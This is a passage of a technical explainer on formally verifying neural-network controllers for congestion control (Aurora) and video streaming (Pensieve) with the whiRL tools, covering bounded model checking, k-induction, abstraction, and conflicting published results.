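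∃ x₁, …, xₖ: I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The user picks l and k. The first l − 1 states are a grace period, after which the controller has until state k to do something good. This is stricter than liveness, because a controller that does so one step late fails. Whether that failure matters depends on how sensible k was as a deadline.

The two whiRL papers classify this kind of requirement differently. Eliyahu and colleagues say that bounded liveness fits neither of their definitions, whereas Amir and colleagues call Pensieve's requirements safety properties because every video ends. The difference is mostly in terminology, because bounded liveness can be expressed as a safety property. Biere and colleagues show how to do this by adding a step counter to the state and a flag that records whether a good state has occurred. A state is then bad if the counter has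 reached the deadline and the flag is still off.

The papers also count k differently. The single-decision counterexamples that Kazak and colleagues counted as k = 2 would be k = 1 for Eliyahu and colleagues. The difference probably depends on whether a decision counts as visible in the state that prompts it or in the next one. The meaning of k is also ambiguous for loops. The formula above counts the repeated state twice, so a state that follows itself needs k = 2 and an alternation between two states needs k = 3. But when describing the Aurora checks, Eliyahu and colleagues seem to use k for the length of the loop, which makes the alternation k = 2.

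### Joining copies of the network

To pose a query about k states, whiRL combines k copies of the controller's network into one network with k times as many inputs and outputs. No connections run between the copies. The input condition P links them by requiring that the first copy's input is an initial state and that each later copy's input is a possible successor of the one before. The output condition Q requires that at least one state is bad, or that none is good.

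P has to include outputs as well as inputs, because a successor state can depend on the network's latest decision. Marabou supports this, but it requires I, T, B and G to consist of linear or piecewise-linear conditions joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

Using k copies of a network with n ReLUs makes the query much harder, raising the worst case from 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons to 2ᵏⁿ. Eight copies of Aurora have the same number of neurons as one copy of Pensieve, so a query about eight of Aurora's decisions has the same worst case as a query about one of Pensieve's. Solvers usually do far better than the worst case, but checking still takes much longer as k grows. One of the Aurora requirements took seconds to check for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9, the solver was still running after 24 hours, when the researchers stopped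 it.

Aurora's input is a sliding window, so consecutive inputs share nine of their ten intervals. Eight consecutive inputs therefore give the solver only 51 numbers to choose, 30 for the first and three for each of the other seven, whereas eight separate inputs would give it 240. If Aurora alternates between two states forever, its history must also alternate between two sets of three statistics, which leaves only six numbers to choose. The number of ReLUs stays the same, so the worst-case bound does not improve, but many patterns of active neurons become impossible and the solver can discard them early.

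whiRL 2.0 also tightens bounds, which means working out narrower ranges for the variables in a query. If the input to a ReLU turns out to be always positive or always negative, the solver need not split on it. Kazak and colleagues had suggested another saving in 2019, which was to reuse work done for a small k when solving the query for a larger one. As far as they knew, nobody had yet tried this with neural networks.

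### The toy network over three steps

Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate the encoding by placing their toy network in a simple invented environment. Both inputs always lie between −1 and 1. Each input rises by at most ½ after a positive output and falls by at most ½ after a zero or negative output. The output must always stay below 10, and they check this requirement for k = 3.

Three copies of the network have six inputs and three outputs. The first copy turns x₁ and x₂ into y₁, the second turns x₃ and x₄ into y₂, and the third turns x₅ and x₆ into y₃. The condition P printed in the paper contains some slips. It gives the upper bound of xᵢ as i, where it should be 1, and it treats xᵢ₊₁ as the next value of xᵢ. But x₂ is the other input in the same step, and the next value of x₁ is x₃. Corrected, P reads:

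- −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for all six inputs;
- if y₁ > 0, then xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₊₂ ≤ xᵢ + ½ for i = 1 and 2;
- if y₁ ≤ 0, then xᵢ − ½ ≤ xᵢ₊₂ ≤ xᵢ for i = 1 and 2;
- the same two rules with y₂ in place of y₁, for i = 3 and 4.

Q describes the violation: y₁ ≥ 10 or y₂ ≥ 10 or y₃ ≥ 10.

One run that satisfies P goes from (1, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and then to (0.5, 0.5). The outputs are −18, −13.5 and −9. Each is negative, so the inputs must fall or stay the same, as they do here. None of the outputs is near 10, so this run is not a counterexample.

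There isn't one, since the network's maximum is 4 even for unrestricted inputs. Within the permitted range it reaches that maximum at (−0.4, −1). There h₁ is 0, h₂ is 3, h₃ is 4 and h₄ is 0. The answer is therefore UNSAT for k = 3 and for every other k. (The published figure shows nine weights for ten possible connections, and this calculation takes the missing weight to be 1. If the connection does not exist, the maximum on this range is at most 8, so the answer is the same.)

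The example explains the encoding well, but its answer does not depend on the sequence, because no single input can produce an output of 10. The steps would matter if every run started at (1, 1) and any positive output were bad. While the output is zero or negative, the inputs can fall by at most ½ per step, so both are still at least 0 after two steps. Then h₁ is at least 1, so h₃ is at most max(h₂ − 1, 0) and h₄ is at least h₂, which means the output h₃ − 2h₄ cannot be positive. Bounded model checking returns UNSAT for k = 1, 2 and 3.

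For k = 4, the verifier returns SAT. The run (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0), (−0.5, −0.5) has outputs −18, −9, −3 and 3. The requirement is therefore false, although the checks for k = 1, 2 and 3 found no violation.

### When the model allows too much

An exact T is often too complicated to write down. In those cases, Eliyahu and colleagues use an over-approximation, which is true for every transition that can happen but may also be true for some that cannot.

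Every run of the real system is also a run of the permissive model, so if the model contains no violation, neither does the real system, and an UNSAT answer remains fully valid. A SAT answer is less certain because the counterexample may be spurious, containing a step that could never occur. The statement by Eliyahu and colleagues that any counterexample from bounded model checking is correct therefore holds only if T is exact.

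This can happen with Aurora's three statistics. If delays grow in one interval after another, the latency gradient is positive and the latency ratio should rise above 1. A T that only shifts the history does not enforce that relationship. Unless the user adds more conditions, the solver can choose ten positive gradients together with ten ratios of exactly 1, which a real link is unlikely to produce.

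Suppose that in the toy world a positive output is now good and must eventually occur. The loop query returns SAT with (1, 1) followed by (1, 1), because "falls by at most ½" includes falling by 0. If the environment can leave the inputs unchanged, this is a real violation. If it always lowers them by at least, say, 0.1, the loop is spurious, and the user should add that minimum to T.

So a person has to judge whether the real system could produce each counterexample. Leaving a transition that can really happen out of T is more dangerous, because the solver may then return UNSAT even though the controller fails, with no counterexample to reveal the problem.

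### Proofs for runs of any length

Bounded model checking finds violations, but raising k step by step is a poor way to show that there are none. *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2026), a set of course slides from TU Graz, illustrates this with a program that counts from 0 up to n, jumps back to 0 and repeats. The task is to prove that the counter never exceeds n. Following the program through all its states takes about n steps, which is impractical if n is large, but induction needs only one step. If the counter is at most n now, it either equals n and will next become 0, or is below n and will rise by 1, so it will still be at most n.

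Simple induction can fail even for true properties. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) gives the example of a circuit with three bits that rotate at every step, so that (a, b, c) becomes (c, a, b). The circuit starts at (1, 0, 0) and only ever visits (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so its first two bits are never both 1. Simple induction cannot prove this property, because (1, 0, 1) satisfies it but the next state, (1, 1, 0), does not. The circuit never reaches (1, 0, 1), but the induction step cannot rule that state out.

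k-induction makes the assumption stronger. Instead of one good state, it assumes k good states in a row and asks whether a bad one can follow. For k = 2 the answer is still yes, since (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are both fine and lead to (1, 1, 0). For k = 3 it is no, because the state before (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 0), which is bad itself. Together with a check that the first three states of the actual run are good, this proves the property forever. Bounded model checking supplies that second part, known as the base case.

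Liveness needs no base case. The query in whiRL 2.0 looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

If a controller could avoid good states forever, any k consecutive states from that part of its run would satisfy this formula, so UNSAT proves the liveness property. It also proves the stronger claim that at least one of any k consecutive states is good, which limits how long the controller can go without reaching a good state. Because the formula doesn't require the run to return to an earlier state, the proof also covers runs that never repeat, which the loop query misses.

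This is a small change for Aurora. Every Aurora state is initial, so the new query is the same as whiRL's bounded liveness query with l = 1. Eliyahu and colleagues could already have run it in whiRL, but they used the loop query for Aurora instead. An UNSAT answer to the loop query rules out only loops up to a certain length.

A SAT answer from k-induction usually decides nothing. The sequence may begin in a state that the system never reaches, and even if it begins in an initial state, the good state may arrive at step k + 1. For this reason whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods:

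1. Run bounded model checking for the current k, starting from k = 1. SAT means that the property fails, and the search ends.
2. Otherwise run k-induction for the same k. UNSAT means that the property holds, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise raise k by one and go back to the first step, until time runs out.

The different queries and answers are easy to mix up:

| Query | SAT | UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
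| Safety, k states | A run in the model reaches a bad state | No run reaches a bad state within its first k states |
| Liveness, loop within k states | A run in the model can avoid good states forever | No such loop within k states, but longer loops and runs that never repeat remain possible |
| Bounded liveness | A run in the model misses the deadline | Every run meets the deadline |
| k-induction for liveness | Undecided | Any k consecutive states include a good one, in runs of every length |

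The SAT column includes the words "in the model" because T may allow transitions that the real system cannot make. The UNSAT column also applies to the real system, provided that T includes every transition the system can make.

Bounded model checking and k-induction both fail to settle some true properties. In the rotating circuit, the third bit always becomes 1 within three states of the start. But the unreachable state (0, 0, 0) is its own successor, so for every k the solver can return k copies of it as a sequence without a good state. Bounded model checking finds no violation, k-induction finds no proof, and the alternation between them runs until the time limit. For safety properties of finite systems, Sheeran and colleagues solve this problem by considering only sequences without repeated states. This helps less when states are lists of real numbers, because two states that differ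 by a billionth count as different.

### Leaving inputs out

The last of these techniques, input abstraction, applies over-approximation to individual inputs. The user marks some inputs as irrelevant, and whiRL 2.0 removes the conditions on them, so they can take any value in their range. Each abstract state then stands for many full states. One abstract state can transition to another if at least one of its full states can transition to one of the other's.

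As before, an UNSAT result also holds for the real system, while a SAT result may be spurious, in which case whiRL 2.0 runs the original query. Verification may therefore take longer if the user guesses wrongly, but abstraction cannot produce a false proof. When abstraction works, one query covers many situations. For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues let the inputs for cluster use take any value from 0 to 1, so a single query checked the network's choice at every level of use. The 2019 checks needed separate queries for a half-full cluster and a full one.

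Amir and colleagues also see abstraction as a way to learn which inputs a network relies on. They imagine a property of Aurora that holds whatever the five oldest intervals contain, and they take this as a sign that the policy depends essentially only on the five most recent. That inference is slightly too strong. If the property is that Aurora speeds up on an excellent link, the proof shows that the older intervals cannot stop it from speeding up on such a link. They could still affect how much it speeds up, and they could entirely determine its action on a worse link.

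## Aurora: whether the sender speeds up on a free network

The 2019 check of Custard left open whether the controller would speed up or slow down on a free link. In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check this for its successor, Aurora, and found a case in which Aurora keeps slowing down. Later that year the whiRL 2.0 team published a proof that this can't happen. The two results contradict each other unless they concern different neural networks or different conditions, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

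Eliyahu and colleagues checked the ReLU version of Aurora, which they trained with the default settings in Aurora's public code, against four requirements. All four concern a link on which packets barely queue. In each of the last ten intervals, the latency gradient is between −0.01 and 0.01 and the latency ratio is between 1.00 and 1.01. In two of the requirements, no packets are lost, so every sending ratio is exactly 1. In the other two, every sending ratio is at least 2, which means that at least half the packets are lost. Heavy loss without delay is typical of a link with a shallow buffer, which drops excess packets instead of holding them.

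| Requirement | Sending ratios | Unwanted output | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual change | Exactly 1 | Exactly 0, forever | No counterexample for k up to 10 | Seconds |
| Eventual increase | Exactly 1 | Zero or negative, forever | Fails at k = 2 | Seconds |
| Immediate decrease | At least 2 | Zero or positive, once | Fails at k = 1 | Seconds |
| Eventual decrease | At least 2 | Zero or positive, forever | No counterexample for k up to 8, no answer for 9 and 10 | Seconds to hours, with a limit of 24 hours |

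Immediate decrease is a safety property, and the other three are liveness properties, for which whiRL searches for loops.

The latency limits are tight. On a link with a base delay of 50 milliseconds, a ratio of 1.01 allows half a millisecond of extra delay. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) mention in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* that packet processing in their test environment added about a millisecond of noise, which is 3% of the delay on their standard 30-millisecond link. Unless averaging within each interval removes most of that noise, ten ratios in a row below 1.01 would be rare there even with no other traffic on the link. A proof under these conditions therefore covers only links with very steady latency. Eliyahu and colleagues admit that their choice of constants is "fairly ad hoc".

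### A loop in which the rate keeps falling

In whiRL's counterexample to eventual increase, the link is excellent throughout, yet Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there.

Aurora has 30 inputs, but a solver looking for such a loop with two states has only four numbers to choose. The history alternates between two sets of three statistics, x and y, and the query fixes the sending ratio at 1, so only a gradient and a latency ratio are free in each set. The solver must choose these numbers from narrow ranges so that the network's output is zero or negative in both states. A loop of k states has 2k free numbers, so even the longest loops that whiRL checked for eventual change had only 20.

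If x and y were equal, the loop would be a single repeated state, and the fault would extend to every steady free link, including a completely idle one. The eventual-change check found no constant history on an excellent link with an output of exactly zero. Because the output varies continuously, it must have the same sign for all such histories, as with Custard, so a negative output for one would mean that Aurora slows down for all of them.

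That would be hard to reconcile with the network's training. The retrained network earned rewards similar to the original's, and Jay and colleagues found that the original used almost all of the link's capacity at every speed from 1 to 128 Mbps. So x and y probably differ, and the network probably speeds up when the readings are steady but slows down when they alternate in a particular way.

In one respect, the loop is more plausible on a real link than most, because it sustains itself. A sender that slows down on a free link leaves the link free, so the next interval again brings no loss and little delay. The readings also don't have to repeat exactly, because if both outputs are clearly below zero, slightly different histories will also give negative outputs.

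However, latency in a real loop must return to its starting value each round, so the two gradients should roughly cancel. The published transition relation does not enforce this. Eliyahu and colleagues do not report the four values or the two outputs, so it is unclear whether the counterexample is physically possible and how much noise it could tolerate.

The outputs also determine how fast the rate falls. Under Aurora's formula, an output of −1 divides the rate by 1.025, so repeating it halves the rate in about 28 intervals. An output of −0.01 divides the rate by 1.00025, so halving the rate takes about 2,800 intervals. Both networks fail the requirement, but a user on a short connection might never notice the second network's failure.

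### Why "exactly zero" is a weak test

Aurora passed the eventual-change test because whiRL found no way for it to get stuck at one rate. But the same network failed the eventual-increase test, so it could slow down indefinitely and still pass the first test.

The problem is that Aurora's output is a real number. Pensieve has six options and could easily choose to keep the same bitrate, but for Aurora an output of exactly 0 is the border between speeding up and slowing down. As in the Custard check, ruling out that output does not show whether Aurora speeds up or slows down. Even a counterexample would be only mildly worrying, because a small change in the readings would usually move the output off 0.

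A neural network can also leave the sending rate almost unchanged without ever outputting zero. With a constant output of 0.001, Aurora multiplies its rate by 1.000025 per interval and needs about 28,000 intervals to double it. It would pass the test but leave most of a large link unused for a very long time. A better requirement would exclude a range of small outputs or set a minimum increase. When Zangooei and colleagues returned to Aurora in 2026, they defined their properties with a tolerance for small changes in the output.

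Another experiment by Eliyahu and colleagues suggests that the test is too easy. They trained Aurora for seven episodes and ran the checks at successive stages to see when it learned each requirement. Aurora met eventual change and eventual decrease after the first episode, and it never met the other two. They suspect that networks learn some requirements early because the reward function heavily penalises certain situations. That explanation is plausible for eventual decrease, since Aurora's reward penalises loss. But nothing in the reward penalises an unchanged rate as such, so Aurora probably met eventual change early because the requirement is easy to meet.

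### Slowing down under heavy loss

A good congestion controller should not slow down for every lost packet, because some loss has nothing to do with congestion. For example, packets can be lost when a phone moves from one base station to another. Jay and colleagues tested controllers on a 30 Mbps link that randomly dropped 1% of packets. CUBIC, the standard method on Linux, wasted much of the link's capacity because it halves its rate after any loss. Their learned controller kept using the link.

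Random loss looks much like loss from a shallow buffer, because neither delays the packets that get through. In Aurora's inputs, the two differ mainly in how many packets are lost. With 5% random loss, the highest level in Aurora's training, the sending ratio is about 1.05. A ratio of 2 is too high to be plausibly explained by random loss. A sensible policy should therefore switch, somewhere between these ratios, from ignoring the loss to slowing down.

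Aurora does not do so reliably. In the counterexample to immediate decrease, loss is high and fluctuating, but the neural network outputs 0, so the sending rate stays the same. This history is probably unlike most of Aurora's training data. Training runs started at no more than 150% of the link's capacity, which gives a sending ratio of at most about 1.6 even with random loss. To reach a ratio of 2, Aurora would have had to speed up further on a link that was already overloaded.

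An output of 0 is a borderline violation, since the query counted any output of zero or more. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that Aurora would ever speed up under such loss. Failing to slow down for a single interval also does little harm if the next decision is better.

Eventual decrease covers the more serious case, in which Aurora fails to slow down for as long as the loss lasts. whiRL found no loop of up to eight states in which this happens. These queries are larger than those for a free link because the sending ratio can also vary, giving three free numbers per state and 24 for a loop of eight. The result covers loops of one repeated state, so this neural network slows down whenever heavy loss is constant. This is consistent with the counterexample to immediate decrease, in which the loss fluctuates.

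### A proof that contradicts the counterexample

Amir and colleagues used whiRL 2.0 to prove two liveness properties of Aurora by k-induction, which can cover runs of any length. They proved eventual increase at k = 2 within a few seconds and eventual decrease at k = 5 in about 4.5 hours.

The proof of eventual decrease is much stronger than whiRL's result on loops. If heavy loss and low latency persist, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate, however long the run and whether or not it ever repeats. The query is also harder, because five consecutive states that need not form a loop have 42 free numbers, three for each of the 14 intervals that their histories cover, compared with 15 for a loop of five. whiRL checked loops of five in minutes, although on a different computer.

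Eventual increase means that at least one of any two consecutive decisions on an excellent link raises the rate. Even an undisputed proof of this property would not show that Aurora takes up the free capacity, because the property can hold without the rate growing over time. If the outputs alternate between 1 and −1, the rate repeatedly rises by 2.5% and returns to its old value. If they alternate between 1 and −2, the rate falls by about 2.4% with every pair of decisions.

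whiRL's counterexample contradicts this proof. It alternates between two states that can each follow the other. Both describe an excellent link, but the network doesn't raise the rate in either, so neither state is good. The k-induction query for k = 2 searches for two consecutive states that are not good, so it should have returned SAT. A larger k would not help, because repeating the loop gives a counterexample for every larger k, as Eliyahu and colleagues themselves note. Yet whiRL 2.0 returned UNSAT at k = 2. With the same network, constants and transition relation, one of the two results must be wrong.

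The simplest explanation for the different results would be that the two teams checked different networks. The whiRL 2.0 paper describes Aurora's network as having a single hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons, whereas the design by Jay and colleagues has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons. But 32 and 16 add up to 48, so the description may just be imprecise. The first version of the paper, from May 2021, has the same description and the same proofs.

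The constants might also differ. Amir and colleagues write the latency limits in terms of ε but do not give its value. If ε were much smaller than 0.01, whiRL's loop could lie outside the permitted range. However, they say they proved the properties as Eliyahu and colleagues had formulated them, which suggests that ε was 0.01.

The proof may instead have been about eventual change. Amir and colleagues introduce their two properties as ones that earlier work had formulated but whiRL could not verify. That description fits eventual change and eventual decrease, for which whiRL had found no counterexample up to some k, but not eventual increase, which whiRL had refuted. However, the formal definition in their appendix requires a positive output, and their conference slides list eventual change and eventual increase separately. The slides put k = 2 next to eventual increase, but this doesn't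 settle the question, because the counterexample and the proof both have that length.

Oddly, the whiRL 2.0 paper also relies on the earlier counterexamples elsewhere, saying that previous work had shown Aurora lowering its rate after a history of excellent conditions. One such decrease is compatible with the proof if the next decision is an increase. But the decreases that Eliyahu and colleagues report on an excellent link come from the loop, which the proof rules out.

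Neither the papers nor the slides mention the conflict. The description of the released code, *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), says the package includes the original experiments, but it does not discuss the difference from whiRL's result.

Both teams released their code, so the disagreement should be quick to resolve. Someone could compare the two networks and run the two states of whiRL's loop through the network used for whiRL 2.0. If either output is positive, the networks differ. If neither output is positive and the constants match, the proof is wrong. A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof here because anyone can check it by evaluating the network twice, while an UNSAT result depends on the solver and the encoding being correct. For now, it seems most likely that one trained version of Aurora meets the requirement and another does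 not.

### How bad the wrong decisions can get

Eliyahu and colleagues had suggested replacing hand-picked constants with a search for the conditions under which a requirement holds. For Aurora, whiRL 2.0 includes two such searches, which help show how badly a failed requirement fails.

Amir and colleagues call the results Invariant A and Invariant B. In general, an invariant divides the states into two sets so that no transition leads from the first set to the second. If all the initial states are in the first set and all the bad states are in the second, the system is safe. Aurora's two invariants are simpler and set limits on a single decision, so each query needs only one copy of the network and a whole search takes seconds.

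Invariant A limits how sharply Aurora can slow down on an excellent link. The user chooses the latency limit ε and a precision η, and the sending ratio is 1 throughout. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with two bounds on the output, −M and 0, where M is a very large number.
2. Check whether the output can be as low as the midpoint between the bounds, or lower.
3. If the answer is SAT, move the upper bound to the midpoint. If it is UNSAT, move the lower bound there.
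4. Repeat until the bounds are less than η apart, then return the lower one.

Suppose the lowest possible output is −1.3, M is 8 and η is 0.5. (These numbers are invented, and a real M would be much larger.) The solver returns UNSAT for −4 and −2, SAT for −1, UNSAT for −1.5 and SAT for −1.25. The bounds are now −1.5 and −1.25, so the search returns −1.5. Aurora's output on an excellent link is therefore always above −1.5, and the rate falls by less than 3.7% in any one interval.

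The method works because the answers change only once along the scale. If the output cannot reach −2, it cannot reach −4 either. Each query halves the gap, so even a huge starting range needs few queries.

Amir and colleagues do not report the bound they found for Aurora. A bound on a single decision also gives limited protection, because small decreases add up. If the rate fell by 3.6% per interval, it would halve in 19 intervals. Ruling out a collapse would also require showing that increases outweigh decreases in the long run, and even the disputed proof of eventual increase does not establish that.

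Invariant B concerns how heavy loss must be before Aurora reliably slows down. The user chooses an upper limit P for the sending ratio, and the search looks for a lower limit L such that the output is negative whenever all ten sending ratios lie between L and P. Latency again stays close to its minimum. If the solver finds an input in the current range for which Aurora does not slow down, the search raises L. If there is none, it lowers L to test a wider range. It stops when the highest L known to fail and the lowest L known to work are at most 1 apart.

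That precision is coarse at the lower end. A sending ratio of 2 means 50% loss and a ratio of 3 means 67%, so the search may place the threshold quite far from its true position. The search also relies on the unchecked assumption that Aurora slows down if all ten ratios equal P. The eventual-decrease check supports this assumption for the network that Eliyahu and colleagues used, because that network slows down under any constant heavy loss.

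### Networks with equal rewards but different faults

Amir and colleagues then trained several Aurora networks on the same data until each earned an average reward similar to the original's. When they examined what made these networks violate the requirement to slow down under loss, they found that the cause was not the same for all of them.

Some of the networks slowed down properly, however heavy the loss was, unless the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. Ten ratios between 4 and 7, which mean that 75% to 86% of packets are lost, would cause no trouble, but ratios that varied from 2 to 4 could lead to a wrong decision even though the loss is lighter.

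As a result, the threshold found for Invariant B can depend on the upper limit, P. For example, suppose a network can fail whenever the spread is a factor of 2 or more, and the search starts at L = 2, as in the slides. With P = 10, the range from 2 to 10 fails, 6 to 10 works, and 4 to 10 and 5 to 10 both fail, so the search returns 6. With P = 20, it returns about 10.4. This network therefore has no fixed level of loss above which it always slows down.

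For other networks, mistakes depended on the level of loss rather than the spread. Amir and colleagues give the example of a network that always slows down if all sending ratios lie between 1 and some value M, but not if they can go slightly above M. Such a network makes its mistakes when loss is highest. Taken literally, the example also means that the network would slow down on a perfectly free link. A network like that should not have earned a normal reward, so the lower end of the range was probably meant to be above 1.

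The average reward could not reveal these differences because it depends on training conditions, where such heavy loss is rare. Two networks can behave alike under those conditions and still respond quite differently to 80% loss. This also makes it more plausible that whiRL and whiRL 2.0 produced opposite results because they checked separately trained networks.

A later experiment with far more networks found a similar gap between reward and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), researchers started with more than 100 trained Aurora networks and selected 16 that earned high rewards under training conditions. Only seven of these coped with much heavier congestion.

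## Pensieve: lowest video quality on a fast connection

The Pensieve failures that Kazak and colleagues found in 2019 each involved a single chunk, which is four seconds of video. Two years later, Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check whether the controller could choose the wrong quality throughout a video, and found that it could for short videos. Although every chunk arrived quickly, the network chose the lowest quality for all chunks after the first. They also looked for the opposite mistake, high quality throughout on a slow connection, and found no case of it. Amir and colleagues later used whiRL 2.0 to prove a version of this second result, but their proof covers much less than its description suggests.

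### Turning a whole video into a query

whiRL always takes the most probable bitrate, which Zangooei and colleagues describe as common practice once such a controller is in service, with random choices used only in training. The results would mean less for a player that did choose at random. If the lowest bitrate had a probability of 50% at each of eight decisions, such a player would pick it all eight times in only one video out of 256.

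Each run begins after one chunk at the default bitrate, 750 kbps, so the network's history starts with one real download and seven zeros. From then on, the size of the newest chunk must match the network's latest choice. That size is throughput times download time, a product that Marabou still could not express, so Eliyahu and colleagues fixed one of the two factors in each query, but they do not list the values they used. Fixing a factor hardly matters for a counterexample, but an UNSAT answer covers only the values they tried.

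Both requirements are bounded liveness properties, because the falling number of remaining chunks rules out loops. A violation here is a run of k decisions that are all bad. For the fast connection, a decision is bad if

- the buffer holds at least 4 seconds of video,
- past chunks each took less than 4 seconds to download, and
- the network picks the lowest bitrate, 300 kbps.

For the slow connection, a decision is bad if

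- the buffer holds exactly one chunk, 4 seconds,
- past chunks each took more than 4 seconds to download, and
- the network picks any bitrate above 300 kbps.

A single good decision is enough to pass. On a slow connection, a network could choose the top bitrate for seven chunks and the lowest for one and still meet the requirement. The result does not conflict with the 2019 check, in which Pensieve picked too high a bitrate on a slow connection, because that check allowed no mistakes.

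The conditions on download times presumably apply only to chunks that the player has downloaded, though Eliyahu and colleagues do not say so explicitly. If they applied to all eight entries in the history, the zeros would violate the "more than 4 seconds" condition, and any network would pass the slow-connection check on these short videos.

The published transition relation has no rule for how the buffer changes. In the simulator that Mao and colleagues built for Pensieve, the buffer drains during each download and then gains the 4 seconds of the new chunk. The missing rule doesn't matter on a slow connection, because a 4-second buffer runs empty before the download finishes, the video freezes, and the new chunk brings the buffer back to exactly 4 seconds. On a fast connection, the buffer should grow with every chunk, but without a rule the solver can leave it at 4 seconds throughout. Some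 of its counterexamples may therefore include buffer levels that a real player would not have.

### Short videos at the lowest quality

whiRL found a violation of the fast-connection requirement for every k from 2 to 8. Each counterexample is a complete video of k + 1 chunks, which lasts 4(k + 1) seconds: 12 seconds for k = 2 and 36 seconds for k = 8. The first chunk has the default quality and all the others have the lowest. For the slow connection, whiRL found no violation for any k in the same range.

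The checks took from a few seconds at k = 2 to roughly an hour at k = 8. One of the Aurora checks took hours at k = 8, even though Pensieve has eight times as many neurons as Aurora. The likely reason is that the Pensieve queries leave far fewer values free. Once the download times and bitrates are known, so are the throughputs, and little remains free apart from the buffer.

Each query describes a complete video, so the number of chunks remaining at the start depends on k. The first eight decisions in a three-minute video are therefore not the same as the eight decisions in a 36-second one, even if all the downloads are identical. As a result, the results for short videos, whether successes or failures, do not carry over to longer ones.

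### A 12-second video, chunk by chunk

Eliyahu and colleagues describe their counterexamples but do not give the numbers. The following invented case for k = 2 illustrates such a video. It assumes a steady 5 Mbps connection and follows the buffer rules of Pensieve's simulator.

| Chunk | Buffer before | Bitrate | Download time | Buffer after | Download time at the top bitrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
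| 1 | Empty | 750 kbps (default) | 0.60 s | 4.00 s | 3.44 s |
| 2 | 4.00 s | 300 kbps | 0.24 s | 7.76 s | 3.44 s |
| 3 | 7.76 s | 300 kbps | 0.24 s | 11.52 s | 3.44 s |

Both of the network's decisions are bad. Before chunk 2, its inputs are a throughput of 5 Mbps, a download time of 0.6 seconds, 4 seconds of buffer and two remaining chunks. At that throughput, a top-quality chunk would arrive in 3.44 seconds, before the buffer ran out. Before chunk 3, the margin is even larger, and there is no later chunk to save the buffer for.

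In the simplest version of Pensieve's reward, the three chunks score 0.75 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.9, where the 0.45 is the penalty for the drop in quality. This ignores the wait for the first chunk, which is the same whatever the network does next. Choosing the top bitrate for chunks 2 and 3 would score 5.8, even after a penalty of 3.55 for the jump in quality, and staying at 750 kbps would score 2.25. The penalty for changing quality can't justify the network's choice, because dropping to the lowest bitrate incurs that penalty too.

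In some runs that meet the published conditions, choosing the lowest bitrate is less clearly a mistake. A chunk at 300 kbps is only 1.2 megabits, so it downloads in less than 4 seconds on any connection faster than 0.3 Mbps. Suppose the connection in the example fell to 0.35 Mbps after the first chunk. Chunk 2 would take 3.4 seconds, which still counts as fast. But at 750 kbps, the next bitrate up, chunk 3 would take 8.6 seconds and the video would freeze for about 4 seconds, so the lowest bitrate would be the right choice. A player can sustain 750 kbps only if the connection delivers each lowest-quality chunk in at most 1.6 seconds.

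The 2019 requirement avoided this problem by specifying that chunks at the *highest* bitrate took less than 4 seconds. Eliyahu and colleagues do say that, based on the inputs in their counterexamples, higher resolutions "could and should have been selected". If so, the connections were well above the minimum speed the conditions allow, but it is hard to tell by how much without the numbers.

### Freezing costs more than poor quality

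Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward function explains why one requirement fails and the other holds. The reward heavily penalises rebuffering, so Pensieve learns to avoid high bitrates on slow connections. The reward gives a weaker incentive to use a fast connection fully, and they suggest that strengthening this incentive might fix the failure on fast connections.

On a 0.5 Mbps connection, a top-quality chunk takes 34.4 seconds to download. With 4 seconds in the buffer, the video freezes for the remaining 30.4 seconds, which lowers the score by about 131 points. On a fast connection, choosing a lowest-quality chunk instead of a top-quality one lowers the score by about 4 points, so it would take more than 30 such choices to lose as many points as that one freeze.

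Eliyahu and colleagues trained Pensieve for ten episodes and repeated the checks during training. Pensieve learned very early to meet the requirement that the final network met, which is also what one would expect if breaking it carried such a large penalty.

Training Pensieve on a different reward and running the same checks could test this explanation. Mao and colleagues had already defined a suitable reward that favours high definition. It gives a lowest-quality chunk 1 point and a top-quality chunk 20, and subtracts 8 points for each second of freezing. Moving from lowest to top quality therefore offsets 2.4 seconds of freezing, compared with 0.9 in the simplest version of the reward. If the freezing penalty causes the problem, a network trained on this reward should choose low quality less often. Eliyahu and colleagues report no such comparison.

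The penalty is probably not the whole explanation, though. In Mao and colleagues' tests, networks trained with the same kind of reward came within about 10% to 14% of the best possible score, which they could not have done by streaming everything at 300 kbps. Pensieve evidently can use a good connection under the conditions it was trained for, so something about these short videos must be different.

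### Videos much shorter than any in training

The original Pensieve network trained on a single 193-second video of 48 chunks, so 47 chunks always remained after the first. When eight remained, the player had already downloaded 40, so the history was full of real measurements.

The counterexamples combine a nearly empty history with a small number of remaining chunks, and this never happened in training. The seven counterexamples, from k = 2 to k = 8, contain 35 decisions. In 34 of them, at least one entry in the history is still zero although no more than eight chunks remain. Only the last decision in the 36-second video has a full history, so only its input could have resembled one from training.

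Mao and colleagues also trained a variant on 1,000 synthetic videos with different bitrates and lengths. This would not have helped much here, because each video had at least 20 chunks, or 80 seconds. A network trained on them would never have started a video with fewer than 19 chunks to go.

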